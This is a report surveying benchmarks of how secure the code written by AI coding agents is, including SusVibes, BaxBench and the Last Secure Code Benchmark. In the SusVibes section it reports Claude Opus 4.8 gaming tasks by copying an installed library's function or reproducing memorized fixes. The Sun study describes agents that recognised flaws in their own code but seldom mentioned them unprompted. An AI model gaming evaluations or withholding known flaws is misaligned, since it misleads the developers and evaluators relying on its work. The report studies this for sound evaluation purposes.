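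| *RiskyPy*, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues | Programs with any flaw found | Bandit; Semgrep | 2 small models | 90–95%; 65–67% flawed |
| Copilot studies, 2021 and 2023 | Programs with a flaw | Mainly static analysis | Copilot | About 40%, then about 27% flawed |

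## Independent tests of coding agents and whole applications

Many developers now ask a coding agent for a whole feature, which may involve changes to several files, instead of asking a model for one function and pasting in the answer. People call this vibe coding when the user barely looks at the code. Tests of isolated functions leave out many of the decisions an agent makes when it builds a feature. Since 2025, researchers have therefore built tests in which an AI system changes a real project or writes a whole application, and the researchers then attack the result.

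These tests report the correct-and-secure rate. Suppose an agent produces 100 solutions, of which 80 work, and 30 of those 80 also resist the attacks:

```
correct-and-secure rate                =  30 / 100  =  30%
insecure share of working solutions    =  50 / 80   =  62.5%
```

The 30% is the chance that a request produces code that is fit to use, and the 62.5% is the chance that code which passes the functional tests has a security flaw. A security scan alone can't measure either one, because it doesn't check whether the code works. If 15 of the 20 broken programs contained no security flaw, even a perfect scanner would pass 45 of the 100 solutions, and the agent could raise that number by writing more programs that do nothing.

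Chenail-Larcher and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-4B repair its code whenever the scanner Bandit reported a flaw. The share of programs without a Bandit finding rose from 9.9% to 52.5%, but the share that worked fell from 57.4% to 29.7%. The share that met both conditions rose from 3.0% to 17.8%, a gain of about 15 percentage points, compared with about 43 when counting only the scan results.

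### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

The broadest of these tests is the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, which researchers at the National University of Singapore and Alibaba published in October 2026. It starts from 150 security flaws in seven programming languages. Of these, 115 come from public CVE records, and security experts recreated the other 35, all in Java, from flaws in their own companies' code.

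Each flaw is the basis for three tasks. In the smallest, the agent rewrites only the functions that contained the flaw, on average 155 lines. In the next, it rewrites the whole files containing those functions, and in the largest it rebuilds a bigger part of the source tree, on average 4,120 lines. The specification describes what the code should do and does not mention security. An AI model drafted it from the flawed version without seeing the fix. A second agent, which had the fix, and five security experts then removed anything that gave the fix away or forced the tested agent to repeat the flaw.

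The experts also rewrote the tests for the public flaws. Many of the old tests only searched the source code for certain words, so an agent could have passed by adding a comment that contained them. The new tests attack the running program. To check them, the researchers ran them on four versions of the code. The flawed original had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the fixed version had to pass both. A copy of the flawed version with the fix pasted in as comments had to fail the security tests, and an empty solution had to fail both kinds.

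Six agents attempted each of the 450 tasks once, without internet access and without seeing the tests. The researchers then reran four of the agents with an added sentence asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working solutions | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% | – |
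| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% | 19.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% | – |

Kimi K3's code worked most often but was the least secure, so functional tests would have been a poor guide to choosing an agent. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by only two tasks out of 450, too few to name a winner. Qwen3.8-Max also drafted the specifications and helped write the tests, but it finished in the middle, so there is no sign that this helped it much.

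In one task, careful work still produced insecure code. The agent had to rebuild a Java service that imports settings from an uploaded archive of files in YAML, a text format for data. The YAML library's default parser creates any Java object that a file names, including objects that write to the server's disk. Kimi K3 wrote 33 checks of its own, found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, and passed all 14 functional tests, but it used the default parser and all four attacks succeeded. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe parser, which rejects files that name arbitrary Java objects, and passed every functional and security test.

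Larger tasks did not make the code less secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's correct-and-secure rate rose from 20.0% on the function tasks to 30.7% on the largest ones, although less of its code worked. The researchers suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the original design, including its flaw, while an agent writing the whole module chooses its own design. But success on one task was a poor predictor of success on the others. Even Claude Fable 5 passed all three tasks for only 18 of the 150 flaws.

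The type of flaw made a bigger difference than the choice of agent:

| Type of flaw | What an attacker can do | Works and is secure, all six agents |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Read or overwrite memory outside the intended area | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | Reach or upload files that should be off limits | 24.3% |
| Injection | Turn input into commands or code | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | Create harmful objects from stored data, as in the YAML task | 19.0% |
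| Access control | Act without permission | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | Submit values that the program should refuse | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Make the server fetch something on the attacker's behalf | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | See data that the program should withhold | 0.7% |

Agents did best where the defence is part of writing good code, such as checking that a list is not empty before reading its first item. They did worst where the defence depends on a policy that the specification does not state. In a task from LocalAI, a program for running AI models, agents had to write a function that fetches a file from an address, which may point to the server's own disk. The official fix allows only files in the models folder, but the specification did not mention this limit, and all six agents wrote code that reads any file.

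It is debatable whether that counts as a coding mistake. Veracode left a similar flaw out of its test because a model cannot know which files an application should be able to open. An agent can at least consult the rest of the project. A careful programmer would probably ask, but the agents had no one to ask, so the near-zero rates at the bottom of the table partly reflect missing requirements.

The reminder raised the rate by 15.6 to 21.5 points for three of the four agents, with almost no loss of working code, but by only 1.1 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. With it, 53% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions were secure, compared with 28% without it. It did little to prevent server-side request forgery and information exposure. The researchers conclude that models still lack security knowledge even when reminded. But the size of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain suggests, more hopefully, that it already had the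 knowledge to avoid many of the flaws it produced without the reminder.

### BaxBench and AutoBaxBuilder

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can write a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. Its 392 tasks pair each of 28 applications with each of 14 frameworks, which are ready-made structures for such programs. The model receives a description of the application and of the requests it must answer, but no existing code. The tests send ordinary requests to the finished server, then run prepared exploits against it. For a service that converts ZIP archives, for instance, they check whether an attacker can read a secret or overwrite the server's files.

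The best model in the original experiments, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct code in about 60% of tasks. Vero and colleagues report that their exploits worked, on average, on more than half of each model's correct programs. A copy of the *BaxBench* leaderboard website states that 62% of the best model's solutions are incorrect or insecure, so 38% are both correct and secure. The copy is undated, so that figure cannot be used to judge the models of late 2026.

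BaxBench's exploits probably also make the code look safer than it is. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) uses AI to write new tasks, functional tests and exploits in BaxBench's style. On BaxBench's 28 applications, its exploits flagged more than twice as many solutions as the original exploits did. The researchers checked all 71 generated security tests by hand and found only one unsound, so false alarms cannot explain much of the difference. In 11 of the applications, the new tests checked for the same flaw more thoroughly, for example by trying more forms of attack. But the original tests caught some flaws that the new ones missed, mainly passwords stored as plain text.

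The same work helps separate the effect of the agent from that of the model. When the researchers gave models an agent's tools for the BaxBench tasks, results improved slightly, but a large gap between working and secure code remained. This held with both the human-written and the generated tests.

Results on asking for secure code have changed over time. According to the BaxBench website, security requirements make the task harder and reduce correctness somewhat. In November 2026, several BaxBench researchers tested newer agents on 96 tasks adapted from the AutoBaxBuilder set (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026, *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*). Adding one sentence that told the agent to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities substantially raised the correct-and-secure rate of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 when each wrote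 an application from scratch. Since that rate counts broken code as a failure, any loss of correctness must have been smaller than the gain in security. The next section covers the paper's main experiment, which concerns insecure code already in the project.

### SusVibes

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, created the SusVibes test from past security flaws in open-source Python projects. They searched more than 20,000 recorded security fixes. For each fix they selected, they went back to the version just before it and deleted the feature that contained the flaw. An AI agent then wrote a request for the missing feature. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions average 175 lines. SusVibes originally had 200 tasks, and the version published in 2026 has 186, covering 79 types of flaw.

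The project's existing tests serve as functional tests, and the tests its developers added with the fix serve as security tests. But a developer's test may check for one particular fix and reject another that is just as safe. Zhao and colleagues reviewed all the security tests and rewrote those that were too narrow. Even so, the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* points to a public SusVibes test that checks whether the code calls a certain helper function rather than whether an attack succeeds.

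That test concerns a function that checks passwords in Django, a popular web framework. Checking a password is deliberately slow. The agent's version returned immediately when an account had no usable password, whereas the secure version first runs a dummy calculation so that the reply takes as long as usual. An attacker can measure reply times to find out which usernames exist and then target those people. The agent's function always gave the right answer, so ordinary functional tests would not have caught the problem.

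Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three agent harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 in the SWE-agent harness solved the most tasks, 57.0%, but 79.3% of those solutions had a security flaw, so only 11.8% of tasks had a solution that was both working and secure. Gemini 3 Pro in SWE-agent had the highest rate of working and secure solutions, 12.9%, which is two more of the 186 tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.

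These results already include a short, general reminder about security. Zhao and colleagues then tried two stronger prompts with Claude Sonnet 4:

| Prompt | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent first picks the likely types of flaw from a list | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Prompt names the actual type of flaw | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

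Naming the exact type of flaw increased the number of secure solutions by only about six. When the agent chose the types itself, it picked an average of 7.2 per task, although the tasks average only 1.1, and it still often missed the right one. Some solutions that had been correct and secure also stopped working.

This result may not conflict with the Last Secure Code Benchmark, where one sentence nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The SusVibes experiment compares a general reminder with more specific advice and includes no test without a reminder. Claude Sonnet 4 is also more than a year older than GPT-5.6 Sol, and newer models may make better use of such advice.

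### Newer models on the SusVibes tasks

Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for AI coding, has run newer agents on the original 200 SusVibes tasks since February 2026. It has a commercial interest in low scores, as Veracode does. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* ranks the results. In September, Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, reported a new record of 37.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, with GPT-6 Astra just behind. Compagna (2026) gives the result for Fable 5, and Compagna, in *Best in Class, Novel in Method*, the one for Opus 5. All of Anthropic's models below ran in its own harness, Claude Code:

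| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.8% | 12.3% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.8% | 19.0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
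| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The correct-and-secure rate increased sixfold because the share of solutions that worked nearly doubled and the share of those that were also secure more than tripled. Still, more than half of Fable 5.1's working solutions failed the security tests. Haynes points out that a developer cannot tell which ones without reviewing them all.

The scores exclude solutions that Endor Labs considers cheating. Because the tasks come from public projects, an agent may find the official fix or reproduce it from its training data. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, describes how Claude Opus 4.8 found an installed copy of a library in the project folder and copied the function it was supposed to write, character for character. More often, the model reproduced the fix from its training data. It repeated long comments word for word, or cited the CVE number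 of a flaw that nobody had mentioned. Recall from training accounted for 137 of the 182 confirmed cases. Opus 4.8's score in Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%, mainly because such cases were removed.

The corrected score is a better guide for new software, which has no official fix for a model to have memorized, though a developer who gets a secure function may not care whether it was memorized. Memorization can also make code less secure. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, experts who studied failed attempts found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced a project's original code, including its flaw.

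Endor Labs has also started excluding some tasks that models recognise from the total, so the latest scores are not fully comparable with the older ones. This could hardly account for the whole rise. Even if Endor Labs had removed 30 of 200 tasks and Fable 5.1 would have failed them all, the model's score on the full set would still be about 32%. In a study of repeated runs, Endor Labs found enough random variation to recommend a margin of two to three points, so the difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 is not a clear decline.

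The harness can matter as much as a new model. Endor Labs reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 29% in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, 10 points more than in Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scored 20.7% in Cursor, about six points more. GPT-5.5 had similar correct-and-secure rates in Cursor (24.0%) and OpenAI's own Codex (22.4%), although far more of its solutions worked in Cursor.

### SecureAgentBench, now SecureVibeBench

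SusVibes starts from the version of the code just before developers fixed a flaw, which may be years after someone introduced it. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the agent in the position of the developer who introduced the flaw. The benchmark, originally called SecureAgentBench, has 105 tasks from 41 C and C++ projects, and all of the tasks involve memory safety.

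The researchers searched each project's history for changes that might have introduced the flaw, then ran an input known to trigger it on the versions before and after each change. They kept a change only if the input triggered the flaw in the later version but not in the earlier one. Of 4,993 recorded flaws, 254 passed this check, and further quality checks left 105.

To count as working and secure, a solution must behave like the original developer's code in the project's tests, resist the known attack, and have no new flaws that Chen, Huang and colleagues can find by scanning it with Semgrep. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-agent, wrote working code in 46.7% of tasks and working, secure code in 23.8%. GPT-5 reached 17.1% in the same harness. The task descriptions do not mention security, so the agents worked without a reminder to consider it.

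When the researchers inspected 120 pieces of code that Semgrep had flagged, 49.6% were harmless, 39.0% were risky under certain conditions and only 11.4% were clearly vulnerable. The false alarms had little effect on the scores, because only 4.9% of all solutions failed only because of the Semgrep scan. Counting half of those as secure, to correct for false alarms, would raise the average correct-and-secure rate from 11.6% to about 14%.

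### Comparison with Veracode's results

The SusVibes agent tests support both the improvement that Veracode found in Anthropic's models and its timing. Veracode's scores for these models began to rise only after Claude 4.6. On the SusVibes tasks, the secure share of working code also stayed low up to the 4.6 models and then rose steeply. The two tests used different tasks and different ways of finding flaws, so the improvement is unlikely to be a product of Veracode's scanner. Most of the other agent tests cover a single generation of models, so they cannot confirm a trend.

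Rankings agree less well, and the result depends on what one counts:

| Models compared | Veracode | Agent test, works and is secure | Agent test, secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% and 53% | SusVibes, SWE-agent: 6.5% and 11.8% | 36% and 21% |
| Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 55–60% and about 50% | Endor Labs, Claude Code: 9.5% and 8.4% | 22% and 12% |
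| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 68% and 62% | Endor Labs, Cursor: 24.0% and 20.7% | 28% and 27% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% and 50% | SecureVibeBench, SWE-agent: 17.1% and 23.8% | – |

Gemini 2.5 Pro seems much worse than Claude Sonnet 4 by the correct-and-secure rate, because it completed only 18.3% of the tasks. But its working solutions were more often secure than Claude's, and it also scores higher in Veracode's test. An agent might do better among working solutions just because it solves only the easy tasks, so Zhao and colleagues also compared the models on tasks that all of them had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro still led by 30.4% to 18.3%. Veracode's score, which ignores whether code works, is closer to these comparisons of working solutions than to the correct-and-secure rate.

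The last pair does disagree, but only weakly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat GPT-5 by seven tasks out of 105, which could be chance. SecureVibeBench also covers only memory errors in C and C++, which Veracode does not test, so the same models could rank differently on the two tests.

The tests differ from Veracode's in what they ask for, how they find flaws and what they count:

| Test | Task | How it finds flaws | Score is a share of |
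|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode | Complete one function | One scanner, one targeted flaw | Code that compiles |
| BaxBench | Write a whole server application | Prepared exploits | All solutions |
| SusVibes | Add a feature to a Python project | Security tests from the historical fix | All solutions |
| SecureVibeBench | Make a past change to a C or C++ project | Known attack input, plus a scanner | All solutions |
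| *Last Secure Code Benchmark* | Rewrite functions, files or part of a project | Several attacks on the running program | All solutions |

GPT-5.6 Sol passed 70% of Veracode's tasks but only 24.7% of those in the Last Secure Code Benchmark. Counting only its working solutions raises the second figure to 27.7%, so the choice of denominator explains just three points of the 45-point gap. Running the model as an agent is also unlikely to explain the gap, since agent tools slightly improved results on BaxBench.

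The method used to find flaws probably explains more of the difference. A solution in the Last Secure Code Benchmark faces an average of 6.8 security tests and fails if a single attack works, and AutoBaxBuilder shows how much a more thorough attacker can change the result. False alarms from Veracode's scanner cannot explain the difference, because they would lower its scores, not raise them.

The choice of tasks probably matters most. Veracode writes ordinary small tasks, while three of the agent tests use tasks where a professional developer has already made a mistake. The original developers would score 0% on these by definition, so a rate of 25% does not mean that agents write less secure code than people. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* also favoured harder public flaws, with larger fixes in larger projects.

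SQL injection shows the effect of this selection. Models avoid it in about 84% of Veracode's tasks, where a prepared statement is all they need. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, only 24% of the agents' working solutions avoided it, though that figure is rough because the set has only eight such flaws. Most programmers know about prepared statements, so the SQL injection flaws that remain in real projects are probably the ones that prepared statements do not easily prevent, such as those in queries that let the user choose the sort column.

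## Explanations for the lag, and experiments that test them

Models are better at writing code that works than code that is also secure. Veracode attributes this lag in security to the public code that models learn from, the age of much Java code, the rewards that AI developers use in training, and the difficulty of tracing tainted data. These explanations are hypotheses, because Veracode's test counts flaws without varying anything that might cause them. The results above can be used to check some of their predictions, and three studies from 2026 add experiments.

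### Safe and unsafe code in the training data

Models learn to program largely from public code. As Veracode argued in 2025, developers rarely publish code that does not compile, so a model that learns the patterns well will write valid code. But many public projects contain unfixed security flaws, and a few, such as the teaching application WebGoat, contain them on purpose. Model developers probably don't label the examples as safe or unsafe, so a model learns that both are acceptable answers. Veracode added that most models learn from essentially the same code, which changes slowly. The models' security should therefore be similar and stable.

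This explanation fits the flat averages up to July 2026, but it fits the results for individual flaws less well. In spring 2026, Veracode wrote that a model "generates what it sees most often" and gave the example of SQL, saying that public code has thousands of queries built by joining pieces of text and far fewer prepared statements. If models wrote whatever was most common, they would usually write unsafe queries, but in the same edition they avoided SQL injection in 82% of the tasks.

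A better explanation, also in the post, is that models have seen countless guides and code reviews that flag this way of writing queries as insecure. If models learn from such warnings as well as from example code, they should do best on the most widely discussed flaws. SQL injection is probably among the most discussed and log injection much less so, which matches their pass rates of 82% and 13%.

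The prediction that models would score similarly has also failed. They scored between 49% and 72% in October 2025, and between 44% and 73% a year later.

Anthropic's gains are even harder to explain with a fixed stock of public code. Its models improved from about 50% to 73% in roughly a year, while most of the older public code remained available. In October 2025, Veracode suggested that newer training data might contain fewer SQL injection flaws, which conflicts with its earlier statement that the data had hardly changed. But even a shift in new public code would affect every AI developer, and the largest gains came at only a few companies.

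A weaker version of the explanation is still possible. Public code may shape how a model writes code at first, and its developer can then change that by selecting better examples or by further training. This would make a gain within a year unsurprising, but it would also mean that public code doesn't set the limit on how secure a model's output can be.

### Old habits in Java

Models' pass rate in Java is about 30%, roughly half their rate in the other three languages. Veracode suspects that this, too, comes from the training data. Programmers were writing server software in Java before they recognised SQL injection as a security flaw, so public Java code may contain more unsafe examples. If so, models should do badly in Java even on flaws they usually avoid, and Veracode found that many do.

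A language's age alone cannot explain the lag, since Python is older than Java and JavaScript is about the same age. Java has also offered prepared statements since 1997. The hypothesis holds only if public Java code is older or less safe than public code in the other languages, and Veracode has published no count showing this.

JavaScript did worse than Java in the study by Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues, who had five models complete ten partly written web programs in four languages. Before any attempt to improve the code, the scanner CodeQL and a supplementary script found at least one flaw in an average of 87% of the JavaScript programs, 76% of the Java programs, 68% of the Python programs and 49% of the Go programs.

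However, some of these findings look doubtful. The most common finding in Java and JavaScript, at 43–44% of the total, was that a program passes untrusted data to outside code. In both published examples, CodeQL flags a line that safely passes a user's text to a prepared statement. The ranking of languages evidently depends a lot on what a scanner counts as a flaw. Veracode's low Java score could have a similar cause, although its scanner looks for only one flaw per task.

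### Rewards for working code

After a model has learned from public code, its developer trains it further by rewarding good answers. Veracode argues that these rewards favour code that compiles, passes tests and pleases users. Secure and insecure versions usually do equally well on such measures, so the rewards do little to teach a model to write the secure one. Veracode sees the same incentive among programmers, who get software working first and often never return to its security.

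This explanation predicts that models will learn to write working code faster than secure code, and they have. The agent tests show the same gap. The explanation also allows for rapid gains, because a developer can change its rewards from one model to the next. But outsiders don't know what the rewards are, so they can make almost any result fit the explanation.

In October 2025, Veracode suggested that training for tasks like capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into software, might have made GPT-5's code safer. It noted that OpenAI had reported GPT-5's results in such contests, while most other companies were teaching their models to refuse questions about hacking. Later results count against this idea, since GPT-5.6 Sol was far better than GPT-5.5 at attacking software but hardly better on Veracode's test.

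### Tracing tainted data

In 2025, Veracode thought language models would probably never be able to trace tainted data directly, partly because they would have to process so much code at once. If so, models should do badly on cross-site scripting and log injection, which can require such tracing, and well on SQL injection and cryptography, which do not.

The averages match this explanation, but they are weak evidence because a task with only one function leaves nothing to trace. The explanation also implies that cross-site scripting and log injection should improve together, since both require the same tracing. The attack-based tests of October 2026 instead showed that OpenAI's newer models had become much better at avoiding cross-site scripting but not log injection.

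Familiarity explains this difference better, since only cross-site scripting has a widely known safe form that models can copy. To test tracing directly, researchers could give models whole programs in which some variables are already clean, then check whether the models clean only the others.

### Does reasoning act as a code review?

In October 2025, GPT-5 scored 70% and the non-reasoning GPT-5-chat scored 52%. Veracode suggested that reasoning works "like an internal code review" and catches unsafe code before the model answers. In its announcement, Veracode advised developers to choose reasoning models where possible. In the July 2026 edition, Veracode reported an average of 56% for reasoning models and 51% for the others.

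The gap between the two GPT-5 models is about 14 tasks out of 80, which is too large to confidently attribute to chance. But OpenAI offered GPT-5-chat as the version for conversation and may have trained it differently in other ways. Veracode acknowledged that OpenAI might have trained its reasoning models on security tasks or shown them good examples of reasoning about security. In either case, the benefit would come from that training, and another company's reasoning model might not share it.

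The same list of scores contains a cleaner comparison, in which extra reasoning made no visible difference. OpenAI's o4 Mini scored 59%, and so did o4 Mini High, which is the same model set to reason for longer. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, also scored 59%.

The groups in the July averages are even less alike. Reasoning models became common only in late 2024, so they are newer on average than the other models. If the two averages include every model since 2023, as Veracode's other breakdowns seem to, the five-point gap could reflect the models' age.

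In Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues' tests on web programs, the three models with reasoning produced flawed code in 66% of cases on average, compared with 75% for the two without it. This modestly supports an advantage for reasoning, but the comparison is again between different models, and the advantage disappeared in JavaScript. To settle the question, researchers would have to run one model on the same tasks with reasoning on and off. To show that reasoning works as a review, they would also have to show that the intermediate text identifies the unsafe code and leads the model to replace it.

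### Insecure code in the same project

Veracode keeps other code out of its prompts because it expects a model to copy existing code in the prompt. Sun and colleagues tested this with coding agents by changing how secure the existing code was while keeping the task the same.

In their first experiment, three agents wrote new server applications, 24 in each of four frameworks. The project folder was either empty or held up to five finished applications that the agent did not need for its task. These finished applications either contained the kinds of flaw that the new application might have or avoided them. Compared with an empty folder, insecure finished applications lowered the correct-and-secure rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

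The second experiment used real C and C++ projects, where an agent has to read existing code. Sun and colleagues removed a piece of code that had once contained a memory error and gave the agent a description of what the code should do. They made two versions of each of 20 tasks, one with safe similar code elsewhere in the project and one with unsafe similar code. In one pair, the missing code needed a bounds check, which stops a program from reading or writing beyond a block of memory. GPT-5.6 Sol read a neighbouring file, copied the check when the file had one, and left it out when the file didn't.

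Over five attempts per task, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91% of the time in the safe projects and 42% in the unsafe ones. The average gap for five agents was 35.4 points, and the smallest was 25. This experiment had no functional tests, so these rates count any code that compiles and withstands the known attack as secure. Sun and colleagues made the examples as consistently safe or unsafe as they could, whereas a real project usually contains both. The effect is therefore probably smaller in ordinary projects, but its direction is clear because nothing else differed between the two versions.

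Agents copied particular mistakes from neighbouring applications rather than becoming careless in general. When the flaws in those applications could not occur in the new one, its security changed little and in no consistent direction.

The wording of the request also mattered. Telling agents to follow the project's style widened the gap in the C and C++ tasks to between 39 and 55 points. A warning not to copy bugs, or a general request to follow good security practice, narrowed it to between 11 and 32. With the general request, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 100% in the safe projects but only 68% in the unsafe ones. In the server experiment, agents benefited less from good neighbouring code when warned not to copy bugs than when told to follow its style, so they seem to have relied less on all existing code instead of picking out the safe parts.

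Sun and colleagues then questioned three of the agents about their flawed code. When asked whether the code contained any bugs, the agents identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked in a separate conversation why they had written it that way, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere. All three had been running with reasoning, so their reasoning before answering had not reliably caught the flaws, while a separate question often did. The 69.9% figure probably overstates the agents' ability to find bugs a little, because the researchers asked only about flawed code and did not measure how often the agents would report bugs in sound code.

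The agents rarely mentioned the problem without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in its closing message for 11.8% of flawed solutions, and Claude Opus 5 for 5.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never did.

### Instructions and further training

If models can recognise flaws that they nevertheless write, better instructions might be enough to prevent them. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues compared three kinds of instruction with fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a small set of examples. Each model wrote ten versions of every program under each condition, for a total of 9,600 programs. The table gives the average fall in the number of programs with at least one flaw:

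| Method | All four languages | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the model insecure code to avoid | 12% | 14% | 3% |
| Give it a checklist of security rules | 36% | 60% | 10% |
| Have it write its own security instructions first | 46% | 75% | 19% |
| Fine-tune it on secure examples | 65% | 80% | 41% |

The improvements were larger when weighted by the severity of the flaws, at about 60% for the model's own instructions and 80% for fine-tuning. Showing models insecure code helped least and made results slightly worse in JavaScript, perhaps because the models imitated the code they were told to avoid.

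The Java figures may understate the real improvement. If CodeQL marks even a correct prepared statement as a flaw, a model can follow the instructions perfectly and still fail, so the poor results may not mean that old habits are especially hard to break in Java.

Fine-tuning took only 54 examples per language, which is strong evidence that models can become more secure before public code improves. But the examples included secure solutions to the same ten programs the researchers used for testing, so the models could have learned those particular answers. A check on three new programs with the same types of flaw suggests that they learned more than that. In GPT-4.1's Python code, fine-tuning reduced severity by 83% on the new programs, compared with 74% on the originals. In DeepSeek R1's Java code, the reduction was 61% on the new programs, compared with 79% on the originals. The check does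 not show whether fine-tuning helps with other types of flaw.

Security instructions sometimes led models to introduce new flaws. For example, models checked user input with regular expressions that an attacker could make extremely slow. When DeepSeek R1 followed its own security instructions, the flaw it most often introduced was log injection, because it added log entries without cleaning the text in them. Some programs also stopped working. With the checklist, GPT-5's Python code passed 83% of functional tests, down from 96%.

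More specific advice was not reliably better. In a small trial with three programs, the researchers told models which safe functions to use. Severity fell by 70–73% in Python, but in Java the change ranged from a 37% fall to a 12% rise. The trial did not include log injection, the worst problem in Veracode's test, so it does not show whether a plain instruction to remove line breaks would solve that problem.

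### Confidence in insecure code

A developer with little time might ask the model how likely its code is to be secure, and review only the doubtful cases. This works if the model is well calibrated, meaning that code it rates as 80% likely to be secure is secure about 80% of the time. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested the calibration of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next. The models wrote 36,000 answers to 100 short Python tasks, and in a separate request each model estimated the probability that its code was secure.

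All three were overconfident. GPT-4o-mini's estimates averaged about 60%, while only 14% of its programs both worked and resisted attack. Part of this gap arose because Siddiq and colleagues told the model to assume that its code worked, but counted broken code as insecure. When they looked only at working programs, the average error in the estimates fell by 31–39%, so most of the overconfidence remained.

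On 125 tasks in real projects, where the models had to fix a known flaw, 70–83% of the answers were insecure even though the model had rated them at least 80% likely to be secure. For the short tasks, the paper gives two conflicting ranges for this share, 17.5–38.3% and 9.0–16.9%. The share was much higher in the real projects whichever range is right, but many of the failures there were fixes that did not compile, which are weak evidence of what a model knows about security.

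Siddiq and colleagues also gave the models up to three attempts to repair code that the models seemed unsure about. This made at most 2.4% of the selected programs secure, and two of the models broke about 70% of their working programs in the process. No model succeeded when a repair required replacing an unsafe function. The models tended to keep the function and add superficial checks around it.

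These results look much worse than the agents' 69.9% success in finding their own flaws, but the agents were newer and more capable, and they were asked to find bugs rather than estimate probabilities. The newest models may not have the same calibration errors, but their skill at finding bugs does not show that their stated confidence is reliable.

### From a bare prompt to ordinary use

Veracode's test is roughly equivalent to a developer asking a chatbot for a single function without mentioning security. For such requests, the test is a fair guide to which models are better at avoiding the four flaws. It is a much weaker guide for agents working in existing projects.

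The results may be better there because the project may contain safe code to copy and its owners can add standing instructions. Adding one sentence about security nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's correct-and-secure rate on the Last Secure Code Benchmark. Sun and colleagues' follow-up questions suggest that a separate review of the finished code would catch many of the remaining flaws, though the agent would still have to repair them properly.

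The results may also be worse, because old projects often contain unsafe code and developers commonly ask agents to match the existing style, which is the instruction that made copying worse. A model's score on a bare prompt does not show how strongly it will follow a bad example. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the best models on Veracode's test, but in the C and C++ experiment, unsafe surrounding code affected it more than any other model.

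The model wrote secure code in 42% to 100% of attempts at the same 20 tasks, depending on the surrounding code and one sentence in the prompt. That 58-point range is twice the difference between the best and worst models in Veracode's October 2026 edition. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a team that wants safer code from its agents may gain as much by fixing the unsafe code the agents will read as by switching to a better model.

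## Security flaws found in AI-written code already in use

In July 2026, Veracode's scanner found a flaw in 44% of answers, but every task in the test was one that a programmer can solve insecurely. Most functions in a real program are not like that. Suppose AI writes a program of 1,000 functions in 100 files, and 50 of the functions query a database, use cryptography, put text into a web page or write to a log. If the model fails in 44% of those 50, the program has 22 flawed functions:

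```
share of functions that allow one of the four flaws:   22 / 50     =  44%
share of all functions:                                22 / 1,000  =  2.2%
share of all files:                           at most  22 / 100    =  22%
```

The 50 is invented, and a real program will also have other types of flaws. But all three percentages describe the same code, so we can learn little about a whole codebase from a figure for functions chosen to test security. To find out how often AI-written code in use is flawed, researchers have to collect and examine that code, and the first difficulty is identifying which code AI wrote.

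### Public files that credit an AI tool

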